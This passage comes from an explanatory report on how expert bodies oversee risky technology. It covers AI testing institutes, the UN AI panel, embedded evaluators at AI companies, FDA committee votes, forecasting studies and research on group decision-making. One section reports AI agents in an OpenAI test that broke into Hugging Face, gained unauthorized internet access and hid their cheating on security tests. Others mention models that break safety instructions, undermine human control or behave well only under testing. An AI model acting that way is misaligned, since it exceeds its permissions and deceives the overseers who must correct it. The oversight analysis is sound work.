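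Both complaints can be true, because a government can employ too few technologists and still give them nearly all the seats on its AI committees. If it lacks technical staff, it has to rely on a company's claims about what a model can do. But technical staff alone may check those claims carefully and never ask how a tired driver or a lonely teenager will use the product, which is why the government also needs people who study consequences.

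The economist Scott Wallsten thinks both sides overlook a third kind of knowledge, which is how companies and governments will respond to one another's moves. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) argues that nobody yet understands this well enough, and proposes an institute modelled on the RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose scholars developed ideas such as deterrence and crisis stability in the early decades of the nuclear age. RAND is a good precedent, since the Office of Technology Assessment later relied on crisis stability in its missile defence studies. The institute would have about 14 resident scholars and $12 million a year, from an endowment that its donors could not take back.

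The scholars would not need access to the companies' models, which would make the institute cheaper and more independent. But they would also have to judge whether safety rules actually restrain the companies that adopt them, which would be hard from outside.

### Institutes that test models

Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon created its own within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both governments later dropped "safety" from the names. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies test models and report their findings, but companies do not need their permission to release a model.

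In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. Each ran its own tests of whether the model could help with dangerous biology or cyberattacks, how well it could write software and develop AI, and how well its safeguards worked (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Such tests need both kinds of expertise, because a biologist has to decide which answers would help someone cause an outbreak and a computer scientist has to find out whether the model will give them.

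The institutes published their technical report on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Anthropic could learn from the tests in time to act on them, but the public could not. The institutes had no power to make the company wait, so it is unclear what Anthropic would have done if they had objected.

The tests also left out much of what Oduro and Kneese want governments to study. Oduro and Kneese describe a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers to evaluate AI at three levels: what a system can do, how people behave when they use it, and how it affects society. All four areas tested in 2024 belong to the first level. Tests like these would not have caught the problem with the self-driving cars, because the cars' safety features worked.

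Anthropic also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Its purpose is to separate dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as power stations. Weapons specialists know which details would help a bomb-maker, though much of that knowledge is secret, and Anthropic knows how people write to its models and how to train a classifier. Combining their expertise is sensible for this narrow problem, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the results, as it did with the claim about denaturing in 1946.

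The institutes have given governments some ability to examine models themselves, but they depend on political support. Wallsten describes the American institute as "dismantled and repurposed" in under two years. An institute without licensing duties is easy to change because no company's work depends on its approval. The Office of Technology Assessment was vulnerable in the same way.

### The UN's panel of 40

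The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 (UN Scientific Panel on AI). Secretary-General António Guterres drew up a shortlist, and the Assembly appointed 40 members from all regions in early 2026. They serve as individuals and do not represent their governments or employers. At their first meeting, in March, Guterres told them that no country, company or field of research could see the full picture alone (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

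The panel's leadership reflects that idea. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, and Maria Ressa, an investigative journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members also include the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist who studies how children use the internet. However, most of the 40 members are computer scientists or engineers, so the panel as a whole is less mixed than its leadership.

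The panel must produce a report every year, whereas the climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment. The reports must be relevant to policy but not tell governments what to do. They inform a new UN meeting on AI governance, which governments first held in Geneva in July 2026. The panel can also publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects. It also resembles a project that Bengio leads. That project's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

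The General Assembly barred the UN panel from dealing with military uses of AI. This excludes autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological weapons. A specialist on war could join the panel but would have little chance to use that knowledge. Governments narrowed the panel's agenda in advance, whereas the biologists at Asilomar narrowed their own.

### The July 2026 report

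The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. In its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel concluded that AI's abilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but it may be too late by the time they have it. The panel also found that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Most other countries therefore depend on systems that they can neither build nor inspect.

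The report covers far more than the four areas the testing institutes examined. Its subjects include jobs, farming, child safety, sexual abuse images, mental health and AI's poor performance in many languages. The members' varied backgrounds may explain this range, but so may their mandate, which Guterres had told them was intentionally broad.

The panel listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on employment and the risk that terrorists could use AI to start a pandemic. It also said there was little evidence on whether existing laws and company policies work.

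The members were much less open about their own disagreements. The panel's mandate is to record both consensus and dissent, but the UN report says only that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points divided the members or why, whereas readers of the American biosecurity board's 2012 findings on bird flu could.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make this one of their main complaints in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory group that recommended creating the panel. They think disagreement is normal among 40 experts from different fields and that the panel should have made it visible. They also question why the report gives so much space to advanced AI and catastrophic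 risk, which concern some of the panel's best-known members, and less to the harm existing systems already do. The panel did not explain how it ranked its subjects, so readers cannot tell whether this emphasis reflects the evidence or the members' concerns.

### How independent is the panel?

Tucker and colleagues have broader doubts about who might influence the members. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry, pay for the panel, but the report does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. It also contains no declarations of the members' interests, although Guterres had promised safeguards against conflicts of interest. The World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency both disclose what their experts declare. Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of capture, but they want enough information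 for outsiders to check.

Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. One is Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel also relied on industry employees, but engineers from rival firms could often correct one another. The four company employees on the UN panel could do the same only if they were free to discuss their employers' work, much of which is secret.

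Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel criticised companies for testing their own models, then relied on evidence from those companies and people close to them. One of their weaker examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, although it needs their cooperation to study unreleased models.

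A different criticism concerns the panel's definition of AI, which describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" but does not mention who designs them or sets their goals. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, contrasts it with the OECD's 2019 definition, under which AI systems pursue objectives that humans define. Salvaggio fears that laws based on the panel's wording would make it harder to hold companies responsible. The danger is easy to exaggerate, since the panel's report says elsewhere that decisions about design and deployment are the main causes of harm in one area it studied. Still, Britain's trouble with defining genetic manipulation is a reason to get such wording right before anyone copies it into a law.

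Governments also disagreed about their role. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in administering the panel and choosing its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that left unclear how the panel would write its rules. They had also wanted several UN agencies to support the panel, instead of the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the panel's staff anyway, with help from two other agencies.

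In September the panel stated that its findings do not need the UN's approval and that its staff do not direct its scientific work. This answers part of the criticism, because governments cannot rewrite the panel's conclusions line by line, as they can with the climate panel's summaries. But governments chose the members and limited their subject, and they may be less willing to act on findings they had no part in approving.

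### A brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel's speed proved useful after a serious incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They gained unauthorized internet access and tried to conceal their cheating on security tests.

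The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. It also looked at how aviation and medicine use incident reports and outside scrutiny to manage danger.

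The panel responded quickly, but its briefs receive less scientific checking than its annual report, and it released this one before finishing the edits. Some members also worried about how the public would interpret the danger. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Ressa complains that people treat AI risk either as the end of the world or as nothing to worry about. Bengio wanted to distinguish what scientists know from what they can plausibly infer, and acknowledged that experts still disagree about the inferences. The panel could help by publishing those disagreements.

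On the day the brief appeared, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction. Guterres supported the brief and highlighted the declaration's call to explore a new international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The brief gave governments a common account of the incident, but it probably did not cause the declaration, because diplomats normally negotiate such texts beforehand. Governments will next discuss AI at the UN in New York in May 2027, after the panel's next annual report. There is no known case yet of a law changing because of the panel.

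### Evaluators at Anthropic

Both the UN panel and the testing institutes rely on companies for much of what they know. A company can instead give outsiders a desk, a laptop and access to its internal records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier step in this direction. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models, including the step-by-step reasoning the models produce before they answer.

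METR also reviewed part of a February risk report by Anthropic on the danger that the company's models might automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. This suggests that an outside reviewer can change how a company explains its risks, but it does not show that the company built or released anything differently.

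That September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But in private negotiations in early October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

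On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly without revealing what was removed.

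METR cannot veto Anthropic's decisions either. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the bank. But bank examiners work for a government agency that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. Anthropic also chose its own examiner. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics see the same conflict of interest as in accounting, where companies pick their own auditors, and want governments to regulate instead. METR reduces the conflict by getting its funding from donors and public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

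The people inside the company are mostly technical experts, by design. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators to understand what advanced models can do and how tests of them go wrong. For example, a model may behave well only because it is being tested, which a lawyer or sociologist would probably not detect.

Anthropic uses an evaluator with more knowledge of consequences, but gives it fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. It has the lowest of three tiers of access, so it can study only narrow questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after this review. Details about weapons do call for caution, but Anthropic could redact them, as it does with METR, and still let SecureBio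 publish its conclusions without permission.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. As OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* makes clear, these are pilot projects. Each has a limited subject:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists their questions: whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
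- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings.

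OpenAI can withhold material for security, intellectual property or practical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it would look bad. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

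The rule about employees may matter more than any restriction on computer files. The public would probably have learned much less about reactor cooling in the early 1970s if the Atomic Energy Commission had chosen which of its scientists could talk to its critics, and if what they said had required its confirmation. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked companies to allow private interviews with staff.

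In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that OpenAI has not kept the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators will not be able to read the company's internal messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also regard the agreements as a retreat, though they have their own dispute with the company, which accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They contest the accusation. The dismissals could also make other employees more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

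Under the agreements, OpenAI has given outsiders access to some unreleased models and training records, though no law required it to. Whether the agreements make the models safer will depend on what the evaluators find and how OpenAI responds. Apollo plans two public reports, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to start a longer study in early 2027.

The closest precedent is the American nuclear industry's own inspectors, whose criticism of the Peach Bottom plant had little effect until the government's regulator shut it. California put a different kind of pressure on OpenAI in November by suing it over about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If courts can use an evaluator's findings as evidence, OpenAI has more reason to fix the problems evaluators find, but also more reason to limit what they can publish.

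## What votes, forecasts and group experiments show

We cannot use any of the nine cases to separate the effect of who sat on a body from the effects of its powers, its timing and the politics around it. Researchers have better data on how drug committees vote, how accurately different kinds of experts predict events, and how groups use what their members know. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary decisions rather than disasters, but it allows comparisons that are not possible with the cases.

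### How often the FDA follows its committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can consult an advisory committee before making a difficult decision about a drug. The committee meets in public and usually votes, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote. Most members are doctors or scientists in the relevant field, often joined by a statistician. Drug committees usually also have a consumer representative and a patient representative, who can both vote.

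*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings of drug committees between 2010 and 2021. The committee's vote matched the FDA's later action in 262 of the 298 cases where the two could be compared, or 88 per cent. The FDA approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees supported, but it approved 20 of the 60 they opposed.

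That makes the FDA look more lenient than its advisers, but the result depends on how long after the vote the counting stops. Many of the 20 approvals came years later, when companies may have had better evidence. One year after the vote, the FDA had followed 85 per cent of the positive recommendations on new drugs and 88 per cent of the negative ones. An earlier study of votes from 2008 to 2015 also stopped counting after a year. It found that the FDA was stricter than its committee 62 times and more lenient 21 times, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation.

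Neither study shows how much influence the committees had. They may have persuaded the FDA, or its staff may have already reached the same conclusion from the same data. Officials also decide when to hold a meeting and what to ask. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that half the voters at 88 meetings were temporary members, whom the FDA adds for a particular meeting. An agency could therefore shape a committee to suit the decision it wanted, as one member accused officials of doing with the biosecurity board's vote on bird flu.

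### Whether representatives vote differently

In *FDA Advisory Committees*, Zuckerman (2006) found almost no difference in how members with different backgrounds voted. She analysed 866 votes on 89 drugs and devices by 11 randomly chosen committees. On the drug committees, doctors and scientists each voted for approval 73 per cent of the time, and consumer representatives 75 per cent. But the consumer representatives cast only 36 votes, so the data could reveal only a large difference.

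*FDA Advisory Committees* (Searle Civil Justice Institute, 2013) covered 5,719 votes on 416 drugs between 1997 and 2012. Consumer representatives' odds of voting for approval (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 22 per cent lower than experts' odds, and patient representatives' odds were 34 per cent higher. If an expert had a 63 per cent chance of voting yes, a consumer representative would have a chance of about 57 per cent and a patient representative about 70 per cent.

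The gap was wider on contested drugs. When the researchers left out unanimous votes and compared members voting on the same drug, consumer representatives' odds of voting yes were 43 per cent lower than the experts', and patient representatives' odds were more than twice the experts'. On a drug that split the experts evenly, those odds would mean that about 36 per cent of consumer representatives and 69 per cent of patient representatives voted yes. Someone who has the disease might understandably accept more risk for a chance of treatment. Outsiders are not a single group, and if a committee adds one representative of each kind, their votes may cancel out.

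Consumer and patient representatives cannot vote on the FDA's medical device panels, but the voting members include experts who are neither doctors nor statisticians, such as engineers, epidemiologists and ethicists. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) covers 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016. In those meetings, these experts had about 2.4 times a doctor's odds of voting against approval rather than for it. The sample included only 69 of them, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.6. They also spoke the least, averaging about 210 fewer words per meeting than doctors, when the average member spoke about 1,250.

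All these studies count how people voted, but none establishes who was right. An engineer who votes "no" more often may have noticed a real fault or may just be harder to please. At most, the studies show that some kinds of mixing change how people vote.

Statistical knowledge may matter more than representation. Zuckerman found that between 1998 and 2005, members of the arthritis committee cast 81 of their 83 recorded votes for approval. They unanimously backed the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. At a meeting on another drug, one member admitted to knowing little about statistics and said, "in my ignorance I can be very impressed with the data". A statistician might have been more skeptical, although some of the danger of Vioxx became clear only after many people had taken it for a long time.

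Patient and consumer representatives are not always independent either. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of them, a representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11 per cent, the group took money from the company whose drug was under review. The researchers did not test whether these ties changed any votes.

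Banning members with conflicts of interest also has drawbacks. In 2007 Congress restricted the number of FDA advisers with financial ties to industry. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) reports that the advisers' average expertise then dropped sharply and that they voted for approval more often, which Congress had not intended. The ozone treaty's methyl bromide committee faced the same trade-off between neutrality and knowledge.

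### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overruling a committee is aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, Biogen concluded that a high dose had slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial, though not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Of the eleven members who voted, ten said no and one was uncertain.

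The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It used a faster route that required only evidence that the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that clearing it was reasonably likely to help them. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on that basis for approval. Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree* notes that three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote Daval's study of how often the FDA follows its committees.

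Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. That doesn't prove the committee right, because Medicare had refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, which eliminated most of its market. But the committee had identified the weakness in the evidence before the decision, with little disagreement among its members. Adding another kind of expert would probably not have changed the outcome, because the committee had no power to stop the approval.

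### The committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA was already consulting its committees less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* reported that in April 2025 the health department fired most of the staff who knew how to organise such meetings. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that by September the FDA had held seven meetings since President Trump's return to office, compared with 22 over the same period a year earlier. George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre until he resigned in November, said in September that committee reviews of individual drugs were redundant and took too much work.

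The FDA went against three advisory committee votes in 2025, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies cited in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. From 2020 to 2024, it went against 16 per cent of such votes. The committees held few meetings in 2025, so the change may be partly due to chance. The agency also turned to a different kind of "expert panel" with hand-picked members. RAPS reports that Daval and Kesselheim doubt these panels are lawful, because federal law sets rules for how agencies may take outside advice.

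The committees have since partly recovered. On 30 April 2026 the cancer committee held the first drug meeting in nine months. It voted 6 to 3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7 to 1 for another, as McKenzie reported in *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*. Kyle Diamantas, acting head of the FDA since May, has brought back more meetings. On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill vacancies.

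When a panel is closely divided, one or two new members can decide the vote. In July an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, despite little good evidence that they were safe or effective. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some people take these four as unproven remedies. In *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, Fidler (2026) called the vote a victory for the agenda of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary.

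### Experts and forecasters argue about the end of the world

Votes on drugs rarely show whether one kind of member judges better than another, but forecasts can once their outcomes are known. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together about 170 people. Half were subject experts, mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. The rest were superforecasters, people who had accurately predicted the answers to short-term questions on many subjects. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type. The organisers then merged groups of experts with groups of superforecasters, who argued again and revised their forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours and considered 59 questions.

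The experts and superforecasters barely converged. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at about 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 3 per cent and 0.4 per cent. The participants were volunteers who argued mostly in writing and had little reason to agree. A committee that had to write a joint report might have converged more, but its estimate would not necessarily have been more accurate.

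In 2025 the organisers checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about extinction. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. A few years of results can't show which group's forecasts for 2100 are right, but they give no reason to trust one group over the other.

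### What biosecurity experts thought AI could do

In 2025 the tournament's organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, examined in more detail the biological risk from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. That rose to 1.5 per cent if AI gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

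Most participants expected AI to reach that score only after 2030, but when the researchers tested OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, it already matched the virologists. The experts had misjudged AI, which was not the field most of them knew best. In a mixed body, a member who had recently tested the models, as the government institutes do, could have corrected them at once.

However, a high score on a written test doesn't show that a model can help a beginner do the work. Biologists rely on skills that are hard to write down, such as handling living cells without contaminating them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, some without their usual biological safeguards.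 The novices had eight weeks, few instructions and all the materials they needed. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus widely used in gene therapy.

In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant. When so few people succeed, a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, and the novices with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about experienced biologists or later models.

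### Who predicted the trial best?

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
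| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups' medians were too high, and the virologists' median was the least accurate, although they knew the most about laboratory work. The samples were small and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the ranking is only suggestive.

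The virologists' mistake was mainly about how hard their own craft is to learn, not about AI. They expected 30 per cent of novices to succeed without AI, more than four times the real figure. People who have practised a skill for years often forget what it was like not to have it, so experts can be wrong within their own field as well as outside it. A virologist can know exactly how to grow a virus and still be a poor judge of whether a novice could do it. Someone who teaches beginners might judge that better.

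The superforecasters were not better at everything, however. They tended to predict small changes, which made their forecasts more accurate for this trial but less accurate for the mathematics olympiad. To learn whose judgement to trust, a body would do better to record its members' predictions and score them by subject than to rely on job titles.

Results also seem to change minds more than argument does. Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's predictions. Their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 moved much closer together, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The tournament's participants had argued for far longer but hardly changed their estimates. Participants in the two studies answered different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a divided committee should look for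 an experiment that its members agree would settle part of their dispute.

### Do mixed teams perform better?

Researchers have compared thousands of work teams, mostly in companies. They usually measure the correlation between how varied a team's members are and how well the team performs. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

In 2011 the psychologist Suzanne Bell and colleagues combined earlier studies and found a small positive correlation, roughly 0.1, between team performance and the variety of members' functional backgrounds, such as engineering, marketing and finance. The correlation was strongest in teams that designed new products. In 2024 Lukas Wallrich and colleagues published a much larger analysis, drawing on 615 reports, of differences in demographic background, in jobs and education, and in ways of thinking. Each kind of difference had a positive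 average correlation with performance, but all three correlations were below 0.1.

These effects are very small. If variety and performance both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.1, a team with above-average variety has about a 53 per cent chance of above-average performance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Most of the studies are also observational, so the correlation may arise because good companies are more likely to build mixed teams.

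The averages include teams that gained a lot from their differences and teams that suffered from them. They also come mainly from everyday work, where success means a better product or a satisfied manager. People create mixed bodies for dangerous technologies partly to catch a rare, serious mistake, and a body could do that once in 20 years without raising its average performance much. Still, the averages give little support for expecting large benefits from mixed membership alone.

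### Why groups overlook what only one member knows

Experiments on "hidden profiles" help explain why the benefits are so small. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. In some groups every member read all the information. In others each member read only part of it, although the group together had all of it.

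Suppose candidate A has eight good points and candidate B has four. Every member reads all four of B's good points but only two of A's, and no two members read the same two. Each member then thinks B is ahead four to two, although A is ahead eight to four on everything the group has read. They can discover this only if each member mentions what the others have not read.

Groups usually fail to pool information that is divided among their members. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of Stasser and Titus's student groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers gave each member only part of it, fewer than a quarter did. The students spent their time on facts they had all read and defended the candidate they had preferred at the start. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups with divided information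 were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information.

This is a serious problem for mixed bodies, because their purpose is to bring together people who know different things. When only one member knows a fact, nobody else can raise or confirm it. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch (2009) combined 72 studies and found that teams performed better when members shared more information, but that teams with more varied members tended to share less. Mixed bodies may therefore have the most difficulty sharing information, even though they need it most.

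### Running the meeting

Several changes to how a group works can help, such as telling everyone at the start who knows what. Stasser and two colleagues found in 1995 that groups discussed more of the facts that only one member had when everyone knew which subject each member had extra information about. A chair could introduce the infection specialist as the person to ask about infection, and then put questions to the specialist during the discussion.

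A chair can also postpone the question of what to do. If members begin by announcing which option they prefer, they tend to spend the rest of the meeting defending it. The chair can ask each member to write down, before the meeting, what the others probably don't know and what evidence would change his or her mind. Anne McLaren did something similar for the Warnock Committee when she explained the stages of embryo development before its members chose a limit. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that structured discussion of this kind increases information sharing.

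Real disagreement also helps. In a 2006 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members initially preferred different options solved hidden profiles more often, even when nobody started with the right answer. Disagreement made them talk longer and share more of the information that only one member had. This is a reason to appoint people who are known to disagree, as the Office of Technology Assessment did for its missile defence panel, and not just people with different degrees.

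The order of speaking and voting also matters. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues cite research finding that seating, which can determine who speaks and votes first, significantly affected how members voted. In Zuckerman's transcripts, from a period when members voted aloud in turn, some described pressure to conform, and many criticised a product and then voted for it. The FDA has since had members vote simultaneously, then explain their votes in public. Simultaneous voting makes it harder to copy a neighbour, but it happens after the discussion, so a chair still needs to draw out quieter members earlier.

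These experiments are limited because most use students who learned their special knowledge from a sheet of paper a few minutes earlier and can pass it on in one sentence. An ecologist may need a day to explain to a reactor engineer why a finding matters, and the engineer may have career reasons not to believe it. A real committee therefore probably needs more time together than the experiments suggest. FDA committees usually meet for only a day or two, and because half the voters serve temporarily, many will not have worked together before.
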